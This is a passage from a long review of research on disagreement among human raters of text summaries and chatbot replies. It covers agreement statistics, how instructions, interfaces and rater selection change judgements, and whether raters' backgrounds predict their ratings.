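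Even after this round, the experts' scores differed most on relevance and coherence, which Fabbri and colleagues attributed to the subjective nature of both. But the experts also had little to disagree about on consistency and fluency, because the models did well on both. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 89% of the human scores for consistency and 88% of those for fluency were the top mark. Two people scoring at random in the same proportions would match about 80% of the time on consistency and 78% on fluency, but only 25% on coherence and 32% on relevance. The experts might have disagreed just as much about fluency if the models had written worse sentences. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) dropped fluency because many systems wrote so fluently that it hardly distinguished them.

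The experts also shared a preference that had worried OpenAI. They rated the first three sentences of an article above the reference summary, by 4.14 to 3.77 on relevance and 4.16 to 3.26 on coherence. Many of the reference summaries contained links and teasers for other articles. This supports the OpenAI researchers' conclusion that their labelers had been reasonable to prefer copied sentences for news. (The experts' scores have since become a yardstick for reward models, for instance in Gooding and Mansoor (2023), *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.)

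### One word for several qualities

Some disagreement arises because raters are answering different questions. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on text generation. Only about a dozen concerned summarisation, but research on summarisation uses the same vocabulary. The papers contained 478 evaluations and used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings and "coherence" had eight. Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured, and in fifty cases the question to raters combined two or more qualities.

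Howcroft and colleagues also had trouble agreeing among themselves on which quality a paper had measured. When nine of them independently read the same ten papers, their alpha was 0.12. Working in pairs raised it only to 0.19. They partly blamed the papers for leaving out information a reader would need, and a rater who sees only the word "fluency" has even less information.

Splitting quality into finer parts can lower agreement among raters. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) describes an attempt to rate summaries in several languages on SummEval's four qualities. Agreement was close to zero, apparently because raters struggled to tell the four apart, so the researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

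### When raters talk it over

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, studied how discussion between raters affects their agreement. The summaries were of posts from a German telecommunications company's customer forum. Two master's students in linguistics, serving as experts, rated them on nine qualities, using a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The students first worked separately, then held "mediation meetings" to explain their ratings and try to reach a consensus. They did this for 50 summaries that crowd workers had assembled from sentences in the posts, and later for 27 summaries by TextRank, a simple algorithm that also selects sentences from the source.

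| Cohen's kappa between the two experts | Crowd-made, before | Crowd-made, after | TextRank, before | TextRank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| Grammaticality | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Non-redundancy | −0.01 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Informativeness | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Before the meetings, the experts agreed on grammaticality barely more than they would have by chance. Differences in taste are unlikely to be the reason, since two linguists should have similar ideas of what a grammatical sentence is. They probably hadn't agreed on how many marks to deduct for a given fault. TextRank tended to make the same few mistakes, so deciding how to score one mistake could resolve disagreements about many summaries. Iskender and colleagues think this is why agreement rose more on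 those summaries.

The order of the two rounds makes the result less encouraging. Before rating the TextRank summaries, the same two people had discussed 50 others using the same definitions. Yet when they worked separately again, their kappa for overall quality was below zero, so what they had agreed in the first meetings did not carry over to a new kind of summary. This was a hard test because the new summaries had new faults, but it suggests that the "after" columns mostly show agreement on particular summaries and not a shared standard. Iskender and colleagues themselves note that such meetings tend to make ratings converge. The 95% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached after discussion may need the same caution.

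Averaging ratings from more people can also give a stable result. Iskender and colleagues had 24 crowd workers rate each of the 50 crowd-made summaries. They repeatedly split these workers into two random groups of twelve, and the two groups' average scores for overall quality had a mean correlation of 0.87. With groups of three, the correlation with an earlier set of ratings ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, depending on which workers they drew. They recommend around ten crowd workers per summary, although published studies usually use three.

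These figures give a rough idea of how far two individual workers agreed. The Spearman–Brown formula links the correlation between two single raters, r, to the correlation between the averages of two groups of n raters:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With n at 12 and r₁₂ at 0.87, r is about 0.36. So a dozen people can produce a reliable average even though any two of them agree only weakly. Like an agreement rate, a stable average doesn't show whether raters' differences come from carelessness or taste.

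Unlike SummEval's crowd, these workers gave scores that correlated moderately to very strongly with the experts'. More workers rated each summary than in SummEval. Iskender and colleagues had also used earlier crowd ratings to choose summaries spread evenly from worst to best, and two groups can more easily produce similar rankings when the summaries differ so widely.

### Checking facts instead of giving scores

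Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tried to reduce disagreement by asking raters a simpler question. For their benchmark, RoSE, they broke each reference summary into small facts, called atomic content units. Crowd workers then marked whether each fact was present in a model's summary, and the summary's score was the share of those facts it contained.

Here is an invented reference for the post about the dented car:

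> My roommate returned my car dented and denies doing it. The repair is $600, which I can't afford. How do I raise this without a fight?

It contains roughly five facts:

1. The car came back dented.
2. The roommate denies causing the dent.
3. The repair costs $600.
4. The author can't afford it.
5. The author wants to raise the matter without a fight.

Summary A, which gave the denial and the price but not the question, contains the first four and scores 0.8. Summary B, which gave the friendship and the question, contains the first and last and scores 0.4. A labeler who wants the whole story and one who wants the gist would tick the same boxes, because nobody asks them which summary they prefer.

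Now let someone who wants only the gist write the reference:

> My roommate, a friend of eight years, returned my car dented. How do I bring it up without a fight?

This reference has three facts: the dent, the eight years of friendship and the wish to avoid a fight. B contains all three, and A only the dent. The workers would agree as often as before, but B would win. Any disagreement about what a summary should include is now between the people who might write the reference, and the workers' agreement rate can't measure it.

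The method also weights every fact equally, so the dent counts as much as the price. A summary that added "she has offered to pay half" would not lose points for inventing this, unless it was longer than the reference and the researchers applied their length penalty. The basic score also doesn't depend on whether the sentences are in a sensible order.

Liu and colleagues also asked workers from the same pool to rate summaries by 12 systems in three more conventional ways, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with three workers per summary. The last column gives the correlation between a system's average score and the average length of its summaries.

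| What the workers judged | Alpha | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each fact from the reference is present | 0.75 | −0.30 (with length penalty) |
| How similar the summary is to the reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| How well it covers the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| How good it is, without seeing the article | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Low agreement here can't simply mean that the workers were bad, since workers from this pool reached 0.75 on the simpler question. (The screen matters as well: the six trained raters of Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had an average kappa of 0.59 with their usual interface and 0.46 with a new one.)

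The workers agreed more when they hadn't seen the article than when they had. Reading it also made little difference to which systems they liked (the systems' scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93). In both cases they seem to have rewarded longer summaries. The scores for covering the article had almost no correlation with the fact-by-fact scores (−0.09), so checking facts measured something different, rather than the same opinion more precisely. In a second comparison, GPT-3 had the highest average rating for covering the article, 3.76, but the smallest share of reference facts, 27%.

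A small result from Liu and colleagues suggests that raters may have settled tastes. Four workers' scores for how well summaries covered the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the scores the same workers gave without seeing the article, but only 0.19 with other workers' coverage scores. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern, whereas a liking for a certain kind of text would. The comparison is close to having the same person rate a summary twice, which researchers rarely do. However, each worker had rated only about 20 examples, and some may have remembered their earlier scores.

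### Hiring people who agree

A team can also raise agreement by choosing its raters. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) had 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers study definitions of six qualities, then say whether each of three summaries had them. Only the 26 who passed an attention check and matched the researchers' answers with at most one mistake could continue. The next task was about an hour of scoring summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the important content, and 12 workers finished it.

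In the final test, workers scored 120 summaries from 1 to 5 for how much information each summary shared with a reference. Eight of the selected workers completed the test, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53. Among 276 unselected workers, alpha was 0.08.

Some of the people who dropped out were clearly careless raters rather than careful ones with unusual tastes. In the first stage, 62 of the 200 failed the attention check, which told them in highlighted text to ignore the task and choose certain answers. Leaving them out raised the average alpha for that stage from 0.25 to 0.41. One worker who passed the first stage later submitted scores faster than most people could have read the articles.

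But selecting raters for agreement can exclude careful raters whose preferences are in the minority. Suppose 100 careful raters compare fuller summaries with shorter ones, and 60 prefer the fuller ones and 40 the shorter. Each of the 60 agrees with 59 others, and each of the 40 agrees with 39. If a team keeps only those who agree with at least half of the others, it keeps all of the 60 and none of the 40. Agreement rises from about 52% to 100%, though none of the excluded raters made a mistake. A majority vote among all 100 would also go against the 40, but the labeler-level data would still include their choices, which are missing if the team never hires them.

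Zhang and colleagues compared their workers' scores with experts' scores on 50 questions from the final test. The correlation was 0.03, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or nonexistent. GPT-4's scores on the same questions correlated with the experts' at 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96), which makes it less likely that the experts' scores were noise. Still, the experts' alpha was only 0.52, so their scores were not a firm standard of correctness. The result neither proves the objection nor gives a reason to dismiss it, and Zhang and colleagues say that high agreement in their process doesn't guarantee correct ratings.

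### Summaries by current models

Most of these studies used systems from before ChatGPT, some of which repeated words or invented facts. Current models make fewer such errors, so taste might account for more of the disagreement that remains. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how far apart two summaries are in quality, so agreement might also fall if current models' summaries are closer in quality. The evidence so far fits both predictions but doesn't test them well.

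In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, three crowd workers scored each summary on four qualities and ranked human-written summaries against those of five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, but lower than GPT and Claude on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25, so a rater's overall ranking could depend on which qualities mattered more to them. The researchers monitored agreement against a minimum alpha of 0.7, which helps with quality control but doesn't show how much raters would differ without it.

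*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that raters of summaries agreed less on clarity than on other qualities. Their agreement index for clarity was 0.68. This index compares the spread of scores with the largest possible spread, and random scores on a five-point scale would give about 0.5. An index of 0.68 therefore indicates much weaker agreement than an alpha of 0.68.

The best recent figures on comparisons concern long research reports, not summaries. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a group of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.43), almost the same as OpenAI's labelers in 2020. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). This may be because taste matters more in the last two,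 or because claims about law are easier to check.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so the practical upper limit for a model trained on these judgements should be higher than the 71.4% the paper uses. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and two of the three agreed on the rest. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time. No real model could predict every majority, because some arise by chance.

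Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, reject agreement between raters as a sign of quality when readers have different needs. They recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions from their own work. For each question, two language models each summarised the same ten paper abstracts twice, once with a description of the reader and once without. The volunteer then compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament and could reject both in a pair. Nobody else judged that volunteer's summaries. Cachola and colleagues argue that agreement among people with different backgrounds would suggest that the study had failed to capture their needs.

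That position is sensible when each summary has only one reader. Cachola and colleagues also found that automatic measures of quality matched the volunteers' choices poorly, but without repeat ratings it is unclear how much of that mismatch comes from the volunteers' mistakes.

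## Experiments on instructions, scales and interfaces

When two people disagree about a text, the cause may be the text, the people, or the question. Researchers can isolate the effect of the question by keeping the texts and people the same and changing only how they ask. The clearest experiment of this kind used chatbot replies, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

### The same people, asked in two ways

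Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations, each a conversation with two possible replies. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science judged the items in two formats. In one, they saw a single reply and rated its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and either chose the better one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

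Overall agreement was about the same in both formats. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed about different items in each format. The gap between two students' answers on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the gap in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart, which happened with about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 0 means no items in common and 1 means identical sets.

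Mostly different items divided the students in the two formats, which counts against the idea that some items are simply ambiguous. A conversation that can be read in two ways is still ambiguous in another format, so the same items should have divided the students both times. Dropping the ambiguous items raised kappa to 0.70 or more in both formats, but a team that cleaned comparison data this way would mostly drop different items than a team that cleaned ratings.

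The correlation of 0.2 understates how much disagreement depends on the items, because there were only two labelers per item. Suppose 40% of items are ambiguous, each labeler picks at random on those, and both agree on the rest. The two labelers would disagree on 20% of items in each format. But an ambiguous item that divides them in one format has only a 50% chance of dividing them in the other, so the correlation would be about 0.38 even though the ambiguity comes entirely from the items. The overlap of 0.25 also has to be compared with chance. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.15, which suggests that the items do matter somewhat.

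The two formats also measure different kinds of disagreement. If one student gives two replies 5 and 4 and another gives them 2 and 1, the ratings of both replies count as ambiguous, yet the students would choose the same reply in a comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the students to judge "quality" without defining it, to encourage personal interpretations, so each format may have suggested its own definition. Detailed criteria might have made the two sets of answers more alike.

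When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's ratings of the two replies into a choice between them, the result was the opposite of the student's direct choice on 12% of items. Two students made opposite choices on 19% of items when they compared the replies directly, and on 14% when their choices came from ratings. So students contradicted themselves across formats nearly as often as they contradicted each other within one. That is hard to explain if most disagreement comes from settled tastes, since each student would bring the same tastes to both formats.

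### A new screen for comparing summaries

Gooding and colleagues redesigned the interface that six trained raters used to compare summaries. The raters had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries on a plain interface, and the researchers asked them what was wrong with it before building the new one. Clicking on a word now highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, to make overlaps easier to see. The team had hoped agreement would rise, but average kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

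Something other than the new screen may have caused the drop in kappa. The team also changed the task, letting raters pick as many good summaries as they liked and rank them. They used two batches of 500 documents, so the texts probably differed too. The raters were also new to the tool. Kappa recovered to 0.52 on the last 100 documents, which suggests that inexperience caused part of the drop.

Agreement between individual pairs of raters also changed in ways the average does not show. It fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one pair and rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for another. A team that kept or dismissed raters based on their agreement with colleagues might have made different decisions depending on the interface it used.

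All six raters said in written feedback that highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the raters, who were employees, felt they should praise the new tool. The logs were more informative, because how often raters changed their top choice before submitting was related to how well they agreed. Recording these changes could therefore help a team find difficult comparisons without paying a second person to judge them.

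### What labelers learn from examples

Instructions usually include examples, and labelers may copy unintended features of them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such copying in 14 datasets for testing language understanding. The workers mostly wrote questions and did not judge summaries. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one obvious word pattern, and about 60% of the items that workers then produced had the same pattern. In one task about how long events last, all three examples were "how long" questions, as were 88% of the questions in the test data.

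To test whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for the same task with and without examples. The phrase appeared in 68% of questions when students had seen examples and 38% when they hadn't. For a second task, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction was the same in both tasks. The 38% rate without examples also shows that some of the "how long" pattern comes from the task itself.

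Models also learned the patterns. A small model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 55.9 on test questions that had it and 42.2 on those that didn't. A larger model had a smaller gap, scoring 54.5 and 50.0, and training on all the questions narrowed the gap further. Both models had under a billion parameters, so current models may be less sensitive to these patterns.

Labelers of summaries could pick up a pattern in the same way. OpenAI's new labelers in 2020 practised on comparisons that showed them the researchers' choice. If the researchers had usually chosen the fuller summary, labelers might have learned to prefer fuller summaries regardless of the written criteria. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples, which would at least stop everyone from learning the same accidental rule.

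### Errors that confident wording hides

A checklist can also change what an overall score means. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected model outputs for three tasks, including summarising news articles. Some crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error before giving it an overall score from 1 to 5. Others gave only the overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. The first group's overall scores followed the errors more closely, which was enough to swap the top two models. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 without the checklist, but MPT, which misrepresented the source less often, led by 3.77 to 3.66 with it. Both leads are small, but they show how adding a checklist could change which model wins, even if the texts stay the same and nobody is told what to prefer.

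Without a checklist, overall scores depended heavily on whether the model had refused the request and much less on whether it had made factual errors, which take more work to find than refusals.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues kept the task the same but changed the texts by telling the models to write either cautiously or assertively. They hid these instructions from the labelers, then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found themselves. The percentages exclude texts in which the model refused.

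| Tone of the text | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the source: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the source: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the texts became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The instructions had told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so clearer instructions alone probably wouldn't have solved this. The researchers checked only 50 or 60 texts for each tone and knew what they were testing, but the gap for assertive texts is too large for either fact to explain easily.

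The post about the dented car leaves it unclear who dented the door. The summary "My roommate dented my car and is lying about it" is more confident but less accurate than "My roommate returned my car dented and denies doing it". If most labelers trust the confident version, they will agree with each other, and neither an agreement rate nor a majority vote will reveal the mistake.

### One standard for everyone, or each person's own view

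In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should decide in advance whether labelers will all apply one standard, written by the researchers, or give their own views. The first approach is called prescriptive and the second descriptive. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its rules needs prescriptive instructions, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall in between and serve neither purpose well.

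One experiment compared descriptive and prescriptive instructions by having 60 crowdworkers, in three groups of 20, judge the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group got the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

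The prescriptive group agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.78) and the descriptive group 74% (kappa 0.20). The control group agreed no more than the descriptive group, at 73% (kappa 0.15), and tended to disagree about the same posts, so a short definition did little to replace people's own opinions. The gap between the prescriptive group and the other two would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers had picked only posts on which three earlier labelers had split two to one.

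The short instructions Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 didn't mention copying and were closer to the control group's than to the prescriptive group's. By 2020 OpenAI's aim was clearly prescriptive, since it scored labelers on how often they agreed with researchers, but labelers learned how to make trade-offs largely from feedback. Röttger and colleagues say one advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that outsiders can read the standard and object to it, but this advantage doesn't extend to what labelers learned in video calls.

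#### One instruction, written both ways

Here is a prescriptive instruction for comparing the two summaries of the roommate post:

> Which summary meets our criteria better? If a post asks for advice, its summary must include the question. If both summaries include it, choose the one with more of the main facts. Ignore which one you would rather read.

And here is a descriptive one:

> You are scrolling through a forum and see this post. Which summary would you rather have read? There is no right answer, and we don't want you to guess what other people would choose.

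Summary B includes the question and the fuller Summary A doesn't, so labelers should choose B under the prescriptive instruction. Suppose that nine out of ten do and one overlooks the rule. The reward model's loss is then lowest when B scores log 9, or about 2.2 points, more than A. Now suppose that under the descriptive instruction, six of the same ten people choose A because they want the whole story. The loss is then lowest when A scores log 1.5, or about 0.4 points, more than B, so changing only the instruction reverses which summary the model learns to score higher.

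The meaning of a dissenting vote also depends on the instruction. Under the prescriptive instruction, the single vote for A is a mistake that the team can correct or outvote. Under the descriptive instruction, the four votes for B are information about readers that the team asked for, and taking a majority vote discards it.

The prescriptive model will include the question in its summaries of advice posts whether or not readers care about it, while the descriptive model will suit only readers who resemble the ten labelers. Röttger and colleagues think it would take dozens of labelers, perhaps hundreds, to represent opinion on one item accurately, whereas most of OpenAI's comparisons had one labeler.

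People also answer differently when they think about the consequences. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people either reported facts about an item or judged whether it broke a rule based on those facts, such as whether an outfit fitted a description or whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. They were less willing to say an item broke a rule than to say it had the features the rule prohibited. Labelers of summaries may also answer "does this leave out the price?" differently from "is this a bad summary because it leaves out the price?"

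### What written principles leave open

Even a detailed standard can't settle every case, because its principles may conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the latitude this leaves labelers "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. They tried to measure it in two datasets of chatbot replies about safety. For each pair of replies, they had the language model GPT-4o pick the one that better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", or report no clear difference. A pair was in conflict if at least one principle favoured each reply, and in consensus if at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured the other.

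The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed on a reply, labelers still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The researchers chose the principles afterwards, so the labelers had never seen them, and Anthropic had largely left its workers to follow their own intuitions. The principles could also count as agreeing when only one favored a reply and the other 20 favored neither.

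The larger problem is that GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the replies, it went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, but it was only agreeing with its own earlier answers. In Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 15.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. Some of the 28.9% is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o.

Buyl and colleagues' method may be more useful than these figures. They also counted how often choices followed each principle when it conflicted with another, and no principle was followed every time. A team could do the same for summaries by having separate people say which summary covers more and which is more concise, then checking which quality the labelers' overall choices favor when the two conflict. OpenAI told its labelers there were no hard and fast rules for trade-offs, and this check would show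 what rules they followed in practice.

A simpler approach is to ask labelers for their reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guidelines each label rests on, because that link is otherwise lost. If one labeler chooses A and writes "essence" and another chooses B and writes "purpose", they have probably weighed the criteria differently. If a labeler chooses B because A "made up the photos", that labeler misread the post.

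### Whether there was a preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often lack the views that descriptive instructions require them to describe. People asked about politics will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and the same person may give a quite different answer months later. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One classic finding is that people choose one of two options but rate the other higher. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did much the same on 12% of items.

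Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In one, a labeler saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with the same greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the labeler having no preference and 14 to preferences the labeler had constructed on the spot. These counts describe only inconsistent answers. In the wider set of near-identical items that the 44 came from, about 20% of pairs differed by that much, so most answers were fairly stable.

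In the other dataset, people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of answers differed by more than 30 points. Removing the less consistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency pushes judgements in one direction. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also be consistent, so the filter may have kept harsh raters as well as careful ones.

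The best reply is that an unsettled preference can still be worth learning. If someone would choose A over B in three situations out of four, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a gap of log 3 between their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person is weighing good reasons that come to mind at different times. But they object that the model can't distinguish this case from having no preference, or from choices that depend on wording or option order.

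When labelers have no preference between two summaries, their random choices should do limited harm, because they push the two scores together, and equal scores are right when nobody cares which text is better. Choices that depend on how the task is set up are worse, because every labeler sees the same setup and adding more labelers won't cancel the effect. In 2020, OpenAI's labelers read each summary before they saw the post, which probably favours summaries that make sense on their own. OpenAI wanted such summaries, but some of the preference in its data may come from the reading order, and someone who had already seen the post might choose differently.

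Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people often have stable preferences when they compare two concrete texts and one is clearly better. This is true of many pairs of summaries, but probably not of the close ones that cause most of the disagreement.

### Which disagreements to remove

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest handling disagreement according to the kind of task. Counting the words in a summary has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Other tasks allow clear guidelines but still leave some reasonable doubt. An example might be deciding whether "it came back dented" implies that a roommate caused the dent. A third kind of task depends on people's own experience and beliefs. One of Kraus and Kroll's examples is the question "What is a good meeting summary?", and they want researchers to keep and analyse the disagreement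 on such tasks.

They warn against trying to define such concepts exhaustively. In one study of violence on television, researchers worked so hard for high agreement among labelers that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and checking whether each disagreement came from a mistake, unclear instructions, or personal judgement that no clarification would remove. They also recommend practice rounds with feedback, but these could undermine the pilot's purpose if the feedback teaches people which summary to prefer. For the roommate post, a team could tell labelers when they had missed the sentence about the photos without saying whether A or B is better.

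In their own case study, Kraus and Kroll wanted to know which questions to a workplace chatbot call for a personal opinion or a value judgement. They recruited 86 people who resembled the product's users and excluded six who failed an attention check, which left about 16 answers to each of 50 questions. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, which many teams would treat as a failure. Kraus and Kroll used the spread of answers to choose between two filters for the product, which they could not have done with one answer per question.

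## Surveys of whether labelers' backgrounds predict their judgements

Researchers can also ask different labelers the same question and compare their answers by age, gender, race, education or profession. If background shapes judgement, a company that hires mostly young graduates may train a different model from one that hires retired teachers, even if both give the same instructions. OpenAI couldn't check whether background predicted judgement among its 2020 labelers, because their survey answers were anonymous. Most of the surveys that can check this are about offensive language and chatbot safety, and hardly any are about summaries.

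### Summaries of biographies

Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, believed theirs was the first detailed study of how different groups judge summarisation systems. They took the opening paragraphs of 975 Wikipedia biographies and summarised each with two systems, TextRank, from 2004, and MatchSum, from 2020. MatchSum did much better on standard tests. Both systems copy whole sentences from the source, so their summaries differ only in which sentences they include. American workers on Mechanical Turk made about 1,950 choices between the two summaries.

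| Raters | Chose TextRank | Chose MatchSum |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% |
| Women 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% |
| Men 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% |

Women under 30 were the only one of these four groups to choose TextRank more often. Young Black raters also favoured it, by 49% to 43%. Jørgensen and Søgaard report both preferences as statistically significant, but the overall shares suggest that younger women made only about 300 of the choices, so their 2.7-point preference for it could easily be chance. They also chose TextRank 8 to 10 points more often than the other groups did, which is stronger evidence of a difference. However, the study counts ratings, not people, so a few prolific workers could have produced that gap.

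The gap is also small compared with the differences between individuals. Assuming the men and women had the same mix of ages, age and gender together account for about 0.5% of the variation in choices.

TextRank included a biography's first sentence twice as often as MatchSum did, and Jørgensen and Søgaard suggest that the two groups liked having an introduction. This preference is not unique to those groups, since OpenAI's labelers and SummEval's experts also liked the opening sentences of news articles.

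In a second experiment, workers picked the three most important sentences of a biography. MatchSum's summaries shared the most words with the selections of white men (an overlap score of 0.436) and the fewest with those of non-white men (0.347). The groups may disagree about what a summary should cover, but most biographies had only one worker, so the groups mostly worked on different texts. Careless selections would also lower the score.

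### How large the differences are

A difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. With enough ratings, even a tiny difference will be significant. A separate measure, the share of variation explained, is the fraction of the spread in people's answers that would disappear if every group had the same average.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset collected from 1,484 Americans. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race, and the four tasks did not include summarising. In one task, 506 people rated how polite emails were on a scale from 1 to 5. Women rated the same emails only 0.04 points lower than men did, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). People with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished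 high school. In another task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and those aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. The largest gap in either task was about 0.6 points, between Black and Hispanic raters' scores for offensiveness.

Some of these p-values are probably too small. Each person rated about 50 emails, and Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between emails but not for some people rating more generously than others. If differences in generosity account for a tenth of the variation, the margin of error on a gender difference should be about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of 1 + 49 × 0.1), and the gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

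Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with older scores for the same comments. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the old scores, and Black and Asian raters' averages about 0.4. They took this as a sign that mostly white people had produced the old scores. The gap could also come from how many ratings went into each group's average. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, perhaps six of those would come from white people and one from a Black person. Individual raters agreed only weakly (alpha was 0.29), so even if every group held the same views, an average of six ratings would correlate with the old scores about 1.6 times as strongly as a single rating, which is roughly the gap they found.

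Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided this problem in one part of their data by having every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans, in roughly balanced groups by age and race, and dropped 19 for poor work, leaving 104. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

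Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India, 252 raters in all. On some conversations, ratings differed widely between groups. When a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe. But across all the conversations, race on its own did not clearly predict ratings. Combinations of race and gender were better predictors. By their estimate, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, though only 24 raters were in the Asian group. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but its direction is unclear. They write in the text that older raters called fewer conversations safe, but in a figure caption that ratings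 of "unsafe" fell with age.

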